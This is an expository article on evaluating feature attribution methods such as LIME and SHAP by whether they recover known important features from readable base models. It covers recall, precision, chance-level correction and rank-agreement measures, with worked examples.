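# Testing explanation methods by whether they recover known important features

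## What does an explanation method claim, and why is the claim hard to check?

An explanation method scores or selects the parts of a model's input that mattered to its predictions. People use these methods on machine-learning models too complicated to read, for example to find out why a model refused a loan or whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that two methods applied to the same prediction often agree only in broad outline. This makes testing important. One way is to set up a case in which the evaluator already knows what mattered, then count how much of it the method finds.

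In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained several classifiers on 2,000 reviews of books and 2,000 reviews of DVDs to predict from a review's words whether it was positive or negative. An explanation of a prediction was a list of up to ten words. Suppose a review reads "A superb book, wonderful from start to finish", the classifier predicts "positive", and an explanation method returns "superb" and "wonderful". The list amounts to a claim that these two words, rather than "book" or "finish", drove the prediction. The classifier may work quite differently from a human reader, but most readers would accept the claim at once because the same words would have driven their own judgement.

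Each word here is a feature, meaning one part of the model's input. In a table of loan applicants, a feature might be the income column, and in a photograph, a pixel or a patch of pixels. The score that a method gives to a feature is its attribution. If a method scores every feature, a short explanation can list only those with the highest scores. Most of the methods below are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time. A word can matter a great deal in one review but hardly at all across the whole dataset.

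Some models need no explanation method. Logistic regression multiplies each word count x_j by a fixed weight w_j, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability, so the weights show directly which words matter. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow, because a reader can trace the yes-or-no checks applied to a review. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that a simple model is its own best explanation. Nobody can read a forest of 1,000 decision trees or a deep neural network in this way, so explanation methods analyze these models after training, using their inputs and outputs or their gradients.

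Researchers also try to build large models that are inherently interpretable, meaning that people can read them directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is a recent attempt. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting without evidence that a model is inherently interpretable. Many researchers once thought this was true of attention, the weights with which a language model combines the words it processes, but later work cast doubt on that.

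### Four ways to score a feature

The tests in this field mostly evaluate explanation methods based on four ideas and their variants. Below, f is the model's output for the class in question, x is the input, and a_j is the attribution of feature j.

The oldest of the four is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes slightly. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of the class probability to explain single predictions. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the reasoning for images. In a linear model the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives:

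a_j = ∂f(x)/∂x_j

Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and drew them as a picture called a "saliency map", which highlights the pixels where a small change would change the score most.

A gradient can be zero even for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2 the output goes from 0 to 1, but it does all its rising before x reaches 1 and is flat from there on, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input b to x and multiplies by the distance:

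a_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). The baseline b represents the absence of signal. For images it is commonly a black picture, and for review text *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the empty string as an example.

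Removal is simpler. Take the feature out, run the model again and record the difference:

a_j = f(x) − f(x without j)

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this to words and phrases in sentiment analysis. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 existing methods use the same principle. A word can be removed by setting its count to zero, but a model that expects a patient's age cannot run without one. Some methods insert a neutral value, some average the prediction over many values, and others train a separate model without the feature. Removing features one at a time can also miss important features when any one of them is enough to produce the output. For example, a toy classifier might output 1 if a review contains "superb" or "wonderful" and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word from the review above leaves the output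 at 1, so both words score zero.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, gets around this by deleting many words at once. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Write the review as a row x′ of ones, one for each distinct word it contains.
2. Make many altered copies, each keeping a random number of randomly chosen words, and run the classifier on every copy. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 copies per explanation for the product reviews.
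3. Give each copy z the weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original review and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away. Copies that resemble the original count for more.
4. Find the linear function g(z′) = w·z′, with at most K non-zero weights, that makes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies as small as possible.

Here z′ is the row of ones and zeros that marks which words a copy kept. Solving step 4 exactly takes too much computation, so LIME first selects K words with the Lasso, a regression technique that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. The fitted weights are the attributions. For the toy classifier, both words get the same positive weight because the copies that lack both of them score 0. The procedure uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that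 LIME can fail where the model is strongly non-linear even close to the review, since no linear function then describes the model well.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Start with no features, add them one by one in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature j arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and there are d features, then

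a_j = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. In the toy classifier "superb" adds 1 if it arrives before "wonderful" and nothing if it arrives after, so each word gets 1/2. The cost rises quickly: ten words have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Practical methods sample.

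Lundberg and Lee based SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula, defining v(S) as the model's expected output given only the values of the features in S. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy three conditions. The attributions and a base value must sum to the model's output; an absent feature must get zero; and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if one removes its limit on the number of words and replaces its distance weights with a particular formula. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is w_j(x_j − E[x_j]), the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

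*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that gradients, integrated gradients, one-at-a-time removal, LIME and the regression form of SHAP all approximate the model with a linear function near the input. They differ in which nearby inputs the approximation covers and in how they measure its error. Two of these methods, both implemented correctly, can therefore identify different words as important in the same review.

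The list of words can also be read in more than one way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that a selected set of features can mean either that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. In the toy classifier, "superb" alone is enough for a positive prediction, but the prediction stays positive when the word is removed. Researchers disagree about which of these kinds of importance a test should reward.

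### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse the two, which is dangerous. For example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation, may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

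Credit decisions raise the same problem in law. Lenders in the United States who deny an application must state their principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues cite the rule's official interpretation, which requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. Otherwise a lender could give an innocuous reason when the real one was a protected characteristic.

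A faithful explanation can look absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Someone judging the explanation by common sense would rate it poorly, even though it pointed to a real fault in the data and the classifier.

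For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. The same objection applies to answers that people write in advance. The HateExplain benchmark, for example, asks annotators to highlight the text that justifies their own decisions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, rightly classifies comparisons with such highlights as tests of plausibility, because they show whether the reasons a method attributes to the model resemble a person's.

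An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model made its decisions.

### Where a known answer can come from

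Faithfulness is hard to test directly because the test requires comparing the attributions with the true importance of each feature. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) points out that if someone could extract the true importances from an opaque model, the model would not be opaque and nobody would need the explanation.

Evaluators have tried to test explanations without knowing the correct one. A common check deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data. Another check measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. But a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, so a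 correct explanation may highlight features outside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical check they could think of distinguished a faulty explanation from a faulty model or from the effects of altering the input. Akhavan Rahnama uses the term "blame problem" for the uncertainty over whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

In a recovery test, the evaluator sets up a case in which the important features are known beforehand, then runs the explanation method without giving it that information. The score is the fraction of those features that the explanation contains, or a similar measure of agreement.

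Knowledge of the important features can come from the data. An evaluator can write the rule that generates the labels, or alter an existing dataset so that a model has to use a particular feature to do well, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* This gives a data-level reference, an answer based on how the data and labels were made. Evaluators can use it to test explanations of models of any complexity, but a model may not have learned the rule. Suppose an evaluator labels a review positive exactly when it contains "superb", and "wonderful" appears in the same reviews and no others. A classifier that relies only on "wonderful" makes no mistakes on these reviews. An explanation that names "wonderful" is then faithful to the classifier, but an evaluator using the data-level reference would mark it wrong. *AttributionLab* (2023)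 notes that even 100% accuracy on a dataset does not show that a model has learned the true labelling process.

The other source is the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees small enough to read. Evaluators can also set a neural network's weights by hand, as in *AttributionLab*, so that they know what it computes. Either way, the evaluator gets a model-level reference, an answer that follows from what the model does.

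The choice between the two depends partly on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts credit scoring with biological discovery. An applicant who wants to know why a bank's model refused a loan needs an account of that model, while a biologist may care about the model only as a way of learning which genes matter. Faithfulness concerns the model, so the model-level reference tests it more directly. Akhavan Rahnama favours references from readable models because a wrong answer then counts against the explanation alone, but adds that success on a readable model does not guarantee success on the opaque models these methods were developed to explain.

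## How does a test with a readable base model work?

A base model is a model simple enough to read, such as the logistic regressions and decision trees on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME. They ran the experiment separately on the book reviews and the DVD reviews, in these steps:

1. Split the 2,000 reviews into 1,600 for training and 400 for testing.
2. Train a decision tree and a sparse logistic regression, meaning one in which most words have a weight of zero. Both treat a review as a bag of words, so word order plays no part. Restrict each model so that it never uses more than ten words on any one review.
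3. For every test review, write down the words that the base model used. These form the gold set, the features that the test treats as truly important.
4. Have an explanation method list up to ten words for the same prediction, without giving it the gold set.
5. Compute recall, the fraction of the gold set that the explanation contains, and average it over the 400 test reviews.

The test compared LIME with three other methods. Random selection picks ten words by chance. Greedy removal deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, and stops when the prediction changes or when it has deleted ten words. The deleted words are the explanation. Parzen, the gradient method from the 2009 paper *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, builds a smooth approximation of the whole classifier, then lists the ten features with the largest gradients, positive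 or negative.

### One review by hand

Suppose a book review has 40 distinct words and the logistic regression gives a non-zero weight to four of them: "superb" (1.4), "wonderful" (0.9), "classic" (0.5) and "slow" (−0.6). The weights add up to 2.2, which corresponds to a 90% probability that the review is positive if the model has no constant term. Deleting any of the other 36 words would not change this probability, so the gold set G is these four words.

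Now suppose an explanation E lists ten words, among them "superb", "wonderful" and "slow", but leaves out "classic". Then

recall = |E ∩ G| / |G| = 3/4 = 0.75

The seven surplus words do not lower recall. Missing "superb" would have lowered it as much as missing "classic", although "superb" has almost three times the weight. Ten words drawn at random from the 40 would include one of the four important words on average, for a recall of 0.25.

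Averaging over reviews counts each review equally, however many gold words it has. If a second review has one gold word and the explanation lists it, the average is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875, although the method found four of the five gold words overall, which is 0.8.

Greedy removal does worse on the first review. It deletes "superb", which leaves a total of 0.8 and a positive prediction. It then deletes "wonderful", which lowers the total to −0.1 and makes the prediction negative, so the procedure stops. Its explanation has two words and its recall is 0.5. It stops before reaching "classic", and it would not have chosen "slow" because deleting that word makes the review look more positive. Greedy's low recall is therefore partly due to its stopping rule and to its selecting only words that support the predicted class.

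### What the methods recovered

Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME recovered more than 90% of the gold features on average for both base models and on both sets of reviews. They concluded that its explanations are faithful to these models. Greedy removal did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but substantially worse on decision trees. Parzen's recall was low overall, which they suggest is probably because a classifier with so many features is hard to approximate.

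Greedy does poorly on trees because it deletes one word at a time, which often doesn't change a tree's prediction. A tree can work like the earlier toy classifier, predicting "positive" if it finds "superb" and checking for "wonderful" only if it doesn't. For a review containing both words, the tree stops at "superb", so the gold set contains only that word. But no single deletion changes the prediction, so greedy has no basis for choosing its first word. This can't happen in a logistic regression, because deleting any gold word changes the total.

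LIME would list both words, as it does for the toy classifier. Its recall would be 1, because the list includes "superb" and the extra word isn't penalized. The tree never checked this review for "wonderful", so LIME's explanation differs from the base model's path, but recall with ten places to fill doesn't measure that difference.

### The ten-feature limit

The limit in step 2 strongly affects how hard the test is. Maas (2020), in *How do you explain that?*, reran the experiment with the original code, adding SHAP and leaving out the greedy and random methods. According to Maas, the code trains the logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total absolute size of the weights and so pushes most of them to zero. The code raises this penalty until the model uses at most ten words from any review. For the decision tree, the limit applies to the words on the path a review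 takes through the tree.

With L2, the common alternative penalty, almost every word in a review would belong to the gold set, because L2 shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero. Maas points out that the 2016 paper describes its logistic regression as using L2, and treats this as a mismatch with the code. But the description probably refers to a later experiment on trust, since the running instructions in *lime experiments*, a copy of the code repository, give the option "l1logreg" for the recovery experiment and plain "logreg" for the trust experiment.

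Few reviews come near the limit of ten gold words. Maas found that the gold set for logistic regression averaged only two to three words per review. The average is low because the penalty has to rise until even the review with the most gold words meets the limit, and by then most reviews have very few left. For the tree, which used more than 200 distinct words in all, Maas gives an average of 1.4 to 1.5. This is probably because most checks on a path find the word absent, and an explanation made up of words from the review can't include absent words.

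An explanation could therefore list ten words but needed to include only two or three gold words, or often just one with trees. Maas blames this for the recall figures above 90%, and I think the criticism is largely right, because a method could rank several irrelevant words above every gold word and still score perfectly.

Maas made the logistic regression test harder by loosening the penalty until the gold set averaged 9.5 words for book reviews, 9.8 for DVD reviews and 7.1 for a third set, reviews of kitchen products. The model now used more than 50 words on some reviews, and Maas counted only the ten with the largest weights. Recall fell, as expected when the gold set is about as long as the explanation. Maas did not change the trees, reasoning that a tree grown to put more words on each path would no longer resemble one anybody would train in practice.

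With the original limit, SHAP recovered every gold word of the logistic regressions on all three sets of reviews. LIME came second on books and DVDs, but Parzen had higher recall than LIME on kitchen products. The repository's instructions include the kitchen dataset, but the 2016 paper does not report results for it. On trees, LIME had the highest recall on all three datasets, followed by SHAP.

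SHAP's perfect score on logistic regression follows from the definition of Shapley values. A word's Shapley value is zero if its weight is zero, because the word never changes the output, and non-zero otherwise, because the word always moves the output in the same direction. With at most ten gold words and ten places, exact Shapley values must recover them all. When a method scores below 100% here, the likely causes are sampling error, approximation or a rule such as the greedy method's early stop. Trees are a better test of how a method handles features that act together.

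### Later variants

Lahiri and Edakunni (2020), in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*, applied the test to tables instead of text. They evaluated their own method, LMTE, which generates artificial data resembling the cases near the one to be explained, then fits a small decision tree with a linear model at the end of each branch. They trained a shallow decision tree as the base model and used the features on each case's path through it as the gold set. The problem of absent words doesn't arise because every row of a table has a value in every column.

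They also changed the length of the explanation. Instead of a fixed number of features, they took the half with the highest attributions and counted how much of the path it contained:

| Dataset | LIME | LMTE |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Heart | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Pima | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Lahiri and Edakunni describe both methods as highly faithful, but a randomly chosen half of the features would recover half of the path on average, so 0.72 is less impressive than it looks. The results also don't favour LMTE, which scores 0.03 and 0.01 higher on two datasets and 0.16 lower on the other, with no error margins given.

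Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, instead used the test to find out which measures of faithfulness to trust on models that nobody can read. They ranked several explanation methods by recall on a readable model, ranked the same methods by each measure, and checked which measure's ranking was closest to the recall ranking.

The base models were logistic regressions, one trained on about 10,400 excerpts from movie reviews and the other on Adults, a table of 15,682 people in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME and random selection, the methods included omission, which deletes one feature at a time, and Anchor, which looks for a rule that keeps the prediction the same when other features change. A "decision boundary" method searched for the smallest set of edits that would change the prediction.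 The main comparison appears to use one feature per explanation, and a further one on Adults uses two. Recall came out as follows:

| Method | Adults, one feature | Adults, two features | Movie reviews, one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Omission | 0.10 | – | 0.05 |
| Decision boundary | 0.32 | – | 0.09 |
| Anchor | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

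The logistic regression's own features complete the ranking as a sixth method, with a recall of 1 by definition.

Ge and colleagues then compared existing measures with one of their own. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the features an explanation identifies as important, and the decision flip ratio is the share of cases in which that deletion changes the predicted class. Their counterfactual score changes the values of these features instead of deleting them. It divides the share of predictions that change by the average distance the inputs had to move, so a method scores well if small edits to the features it identifies change many predictions.

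Kendall's τ measures agreement between rankings as the number of pairs of methods in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. On the Adults dataset, the counterfactual score reached a τ of 1.0, compared with 0.73 for comprehensiveness and 0.47 for the decision flip ratio. On movie reviews, it reached 0.87, compared with 0.73 for comprehensiveness and 0.60 for the decision flip ratio.

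These gaps are smaller than they seem, because six methods make only 15 pairs. A score of 0.87 means one pair is in the wrong order, and 0.73 means two are. The advantage over comprehensiveness on movie reviews is therefore one more correctly ordered pair.

The reference ranking also has some odd results, so even perfect agreement with it is a fairly weak test of a measure. On movie reviews, omission recovered less of the gold set than random selection did, though it should do very well in a linear model, where removing a feature changes the total by exactly that feature's contribution. The cause may be how Ge and colleagues chose the gold features, for which they refer readers to a textbook, or how they deleted words from an input of fixed length. On Adults, LIME is far ahead of Anchor with one feature and well behind it with two. Two features picked at random from Adults' twelve should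 recover a sixth of the gold set on average, but the random score is 0.30.

### Two uses of a base model

In all of these experiments, the base model is also the model being explained, so a gold feature missing from the explanation is a fault in the explanation. The model doesn't need to be accurate for the test to work. The logistic regression that Ge and colleagues trained on movie reviews classified only 71% of its test cases correctly, but an explanation can still be right or wrong about which words the model relied on.

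A different kind of test uses the base model as a stand-in for an unknown truth about real data. Suppose a biologist has measured 1,000 genes in patients with and without a disease, and nobody knows which genes matter. The biologist trains a sparse logistic regression, which uses 12 genes, and treats those 12 as the genes that matter. A decision tree trained separately on the same patients uses nine genes, six of them among the 12, so its recall is 6/12 = 0.5.

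Recall is calculated the same way as for LIME but means something different here, because the tree was not built to describe the logistic regression. Where their genes differ, the tree may have missed genes that matter, or the logistic regression may have picked some that don't. Both models may also be equally good. If two genes rise and fall together, either one can be used for prediction, and a sparse model gains little by keeping both. The 12 genes are proxy labels, meaning that they come from a stand-in model because the truly important genes are unknown. Recall against them measures how far the two models agree. It is informative about the disease only if there is separate evidence that the logistic regression found the right genes.

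Correlated features can also make the right importance scores depend on whether the aim is to understand the model or to learn about the world. *Comparison of Contextual Importance and Utility with LIME and Shapley Values* notes that, for learning about the world, a feature with little direct influence on the model may still deserve high importance because it is strongly correlated with features that have a lot. An explanation that serves one aim well can therefore score badly against a gold set built for the other.

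The two uses are easiest to confuse when an evaluator explains an opaque model but takes the gold set from a readable one. For example, an evaluator might run LIME on a neural network trained on the book reviews, then score LIME's lists against the words used by a logistic regression trained on the same reviews. If LIME lists "plot" and the logistic regression gives "plot" no weight, that word takes up a place in LIME's list that a gold word could have filled. But the network may really use "plot", in which case LIME is correct, so the test still has the blame problem that the readable model was supposed to remove.

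Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this with models they could not read, including support vector machines and forests of 1,000 trees. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and labelled a prediction untrustworthy if it changed once they removed those features from the review. They then checked whether a simulated user, relying on the explanation alone, would reach the same verdict. LIME did better than its competitors on every model and both sets of reviews. This test is less direct than checking for recovery of a gold set, but the right answer still came from the behaviour of the model being explained.

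## What does the fraction recovered measure?

Because recall doesn't penalize surplus words, listing all 40 words of the review in the worked example above would have given perfect recall. Zhou and colleagues call this kind of requirement "hackable", because a method can meet it by selecting every feature, and they report precision as well as recall. For a gold set G and an explanation E of K features,

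recall = |E ∩ G| / |G|

precision = |E ∩ G| / K

F1 = 2|E ∩ G| / (K + |G|)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. In that example, the ten-word explanation contains three of the four gold words, which gives it a recall of 0.75, a precision of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.43. The list of all 40 words has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

### Choosing K

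A fixed K limits even a perfect method's score. If the explanation must list ten words and a review has only two gold words, as many did in the 2016 test, precision can't exceed 0.2 and F1 can't exceed 0.33. If the review has 20 gold words, the same ten-word list can't have a recall above 0.5.

Evaluators can avoid both limits by setting K to the size of the gold set. The three denominators are then equal, so recall, precision and F1 are equal too. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) use this design in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*. They simulate tables in which a known set of variables affects the outcome, estimate each variable's importance with several kinds of predictive model, and select as many top-ranked variables as the set contains.

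Setting K to the number of gold words has a drawback, because it gives the scorer information that nobody has in practice. Suppose a method ranks the four gold words of a review first, but gives the fifth word, which the model doesn't use, almost the same attribution as the fourth. With K = 4 the method scores perfectly, although a user who didn't know the right number would have no reason to stop at four. This design therefore tests whether a method ranks important features above unimportant ones, but not whether its attributions show where the important features end.

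Another option is to score every possible cut-off, so that the evaluator doesn't have to choose K. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) computes precision and recall with the threshold set at each attribution value, then takes the area under the resulting curve. If a method ranks the four gold words first, second, fourth and twentieth, for example, precision is 1 at the second gold word, 3/4 at the third and 4/20 at the fourth. The area is larger when gold words rank higher, but it no longer describes any one list that a user would see.

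### The chance level

Suppose a method picks K of a review's n words at random. Each word, gold or not, has a probability of K/n of being picked, so the list contains |G| × K/n gold words on average. Dividing by |G| gives

expected recall = K/n

If a method picks K words at random, its expected recall is K divided by the number of words in the review, regardless of the size of the gold set. With K = 10, that is one half on a 20-word review and one sixth on a 60-word review. On a review of ten words or fewer, every method can list every word, so recall can't distinguish between methods.

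The chance level for precision is |G|/n, which depends on the size of the gold set but not on K. When K equals |G|, the two chance levels are the same.

The size of the gold set affects how much random recall varies. If a 20-word review has one gold word, a random list of ten words is equally likely to have a recall of 0 or 1. Over 400 such reviews, the average recall would usually fall within 0.05 of one half, so an average of 0.6 would be clearly better than chance. On a single review, even a recall of 1 would be weak evidence that a method beats chance.

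Text length can also vary greatly within a dataset. The texts in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) range from 5 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words), and K can differ from one text to the next. If K were fixed at ten, selecting tokens at random would give a recall of 1 on the shortest text and an expected recall of 0.09 on the longest.

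These differences make raw scores from different datasets hard to compare. Suppose a method has a recall of 0.75 on 20-word reviews and 0.70 on 60-word reviews. It seems to do slightly better on the short ones, but it had much more help from chance there. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), which is about finding the short DNA patterns that certain proteins bind to, corrects a score s for its chance level π:

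adjusted score = (s − π) / (1 − π)

The result is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. In the example, it is 0.5 for the short reviews and 0.64 for the long ones, which reverses the order. Scores below chance are negative, but the paper sensibly treats its own values of −0.042 and −0.041 as uninformative rather than as evidence that the attributions avoid the pattern. If the gold set is larger than K, a score of 1 is impossible, and the 1 in the denominator should be K/|G|, the highest possible recall.

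A raw score can look like partial success when it is close to chance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested several models, including the elastic net, a linear regression with a penalty on its weights. They scored a variable by how much the prediction error rose when they removed it and refitted the model. When the outcome depended only on products of variables, the elastic net's mean F1 was 0.365 across 12 settings. In nine of these, 30% of the variables were active, so random selection would score 0.3. In the other three, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen scored only 30 of the 50 variables to save computation, and 15 of those 30 were active, so random selection would score 0.5. Random selection would therefore average 0.35, almost the same as the elastic net, as expected for a linear model, which can't represent a product of two variables.

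For images, the chance level may need to be measured. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies models that read ultrasound scans of the heart. It scores a map by the fraction of the highlighted area that falls inside a ventricle outlined by an expert, a form of precision. The usual chance level is the ventricle's share of the image, but this assumes that an uninformative map spreads its attribution evenly. The network's architecture gives real maps a spatial structure, whether or not they carry information about the scan. The paper therefore scores random maps with the same structure and finds a chance level of 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles take up less of the image. The random selection in the 2016 test serves the same purpose, because it runs on the same reviews as the other methods.

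The chance level also depends on the measure and on any threshold. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), on explaining models that examine tissue slides, calculates it for two unrelated maps whose pixels have random values between 0 and 1. If only pixels above a threshold t count as highlighted, expected precision is 1 − t. Expected intersection over union, the area highlighted in both maps divided by the area highlighted in either, is (1 − t)/(1 + t). At t = 0.5, precision is 0.50 and intersection over union is 0.33. At t = 0.9, they are 0.10 and 0.05. When evaluators measure the share of attribution inside a region they have altered, a random map scores that region's share of the image.

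### Order, sign and size

Recall treats an explanation as a set, so the order, sign and size of the attributions matter only through which features make the list. Suppose the reference scores for four features are (5, 3, 2, 0), and two methods return

A = (5, 2.4, 2.6, 0)

B = (1, 9, 0.5, 0)

The two most important features are the first and the second. A ranks the third feature just above the second, so its recall of the top two is 0.5. B has a recall of 1, although it gives the second feature nine times the score of the first, even though the first is more important.

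Cosine similarity compares the proportions of the scores. It is the sum of the products of matching scores, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. It is 0.99 for A and 0.59 for B. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order. Each method swaps two features that are next to each other in rank, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8 for both.

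*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) defines stricter forms of overlap for comparing two explanations, and evaluators can equally use them to compare an explanation with reference scores. Rank agreement counts a top feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. On rank agreement, A does better than B:

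| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the top two | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rank agreement in the top two | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Error in relative size (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The last row uses the magnitude measure from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, which divides each list by the sum of its absolute scores and takes the root mean square of the differences. B would be more useful to a lender who must state the two main reasons for refusing a loan, and A would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know how much each factor counted.

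Sign matters when features can count against a prediction, although the example has no negative scores. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks features by the absolute value of their attributions, as many evaluations do. Under that rule, reversing every sign in A would leave its recall at 0.5 but lower its cosine similarity to −0.99.

The choice of measure can also change which method comes first on real data. Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023), in *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, explained logistic regressions trained on 20 datasets, using each feature's weight times its value as the reference score. Besides LIME and SHAP, they tested local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in the output. Higher is better on all three measures:

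| Measure | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |

Each method comes first once. Most of the gaps are small, and a test in the paper found no significant difference between the methods on logistic regression (p = 0.83). It is also unclear how the study handled signs. The stated method compares absolute attributions with the reference scores, but one of the averages for linear regression is a cosine of −0.342, which is possible only if at least one of the two lists kept its negative values. If only the reference kept them, a method with perfectly correct attributions could score badly.

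Rahnama and colleagues also give a small worked example, which Akhavan Rahnama repeats in the paper on the blame problem, but its arithmetic is wrong. The reference is (0.32, 0.2, 0.42), and the two explanations are (0.21, 0.1, 0.32) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.12). Both papers claim that rank correlation favours the first explanation while cosine and Euclidean similarity favour the second, but the first is better on all three. Its rank correlation is 1 against −1 for the second, its cosine similarity is 0.99 against 0.82, and its Euclidean distance from the reference is 0.179 against 0.335. The papers print the second explanation's distance as 0.28, which would still leave the first closer to the reference.

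Rank correlation can mislead when many features have no importance. Rahnama and colleagues warn that the order of unimportant features varies randomly, which lowers every method's score. Including these features can also hide serious mistakes in the order of the important ones. Suppose six of ten features have a reference score of zero, the same share as in Yasenov and Adams-Cohen's simulations. An explanation ranks the four important features first, but in reverse order, and gives the other six small, distinct scores. If tied features share their average rank, the correlation over all ten is 0.75. Putting the four in the right order raises it only to 0.89. Over the four important features alone, the correlation is −1 for the reversed order and 1 for the right order. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen leave irrelevant variables out of their rank correlations for this reason.

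### Averaging over instances

Average recall can exceed the fraction of all gold words found, as in the earlier two-review example. The gap is large when a method fails on reviews with many gold words. Suppose 90 reviews have one gold word each, and a method finds all of them. Another ten reviews have nine gold words each, and the method finds three in each. The average recall is 0.93, but the pooled recall is only 0.67, because the method found 120 of the 180 gold words. Both figures are correct, but the average describes a typical review and the pooled figure describes a typical gold word. Reporting recall separately for small and large gold sets would show where the method fails.

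Some reviews may have no gold words, because a sparse model can give every word in a short review a weight of zero. Recall is then 0/0. If this happens in 40 of 400 reviews and a method averages 0.90 on the rest, leaving those 40 out gives an overall recall of 0.90, counting them as 1 gives 0.91, and counting them as 0 gives 0.81.

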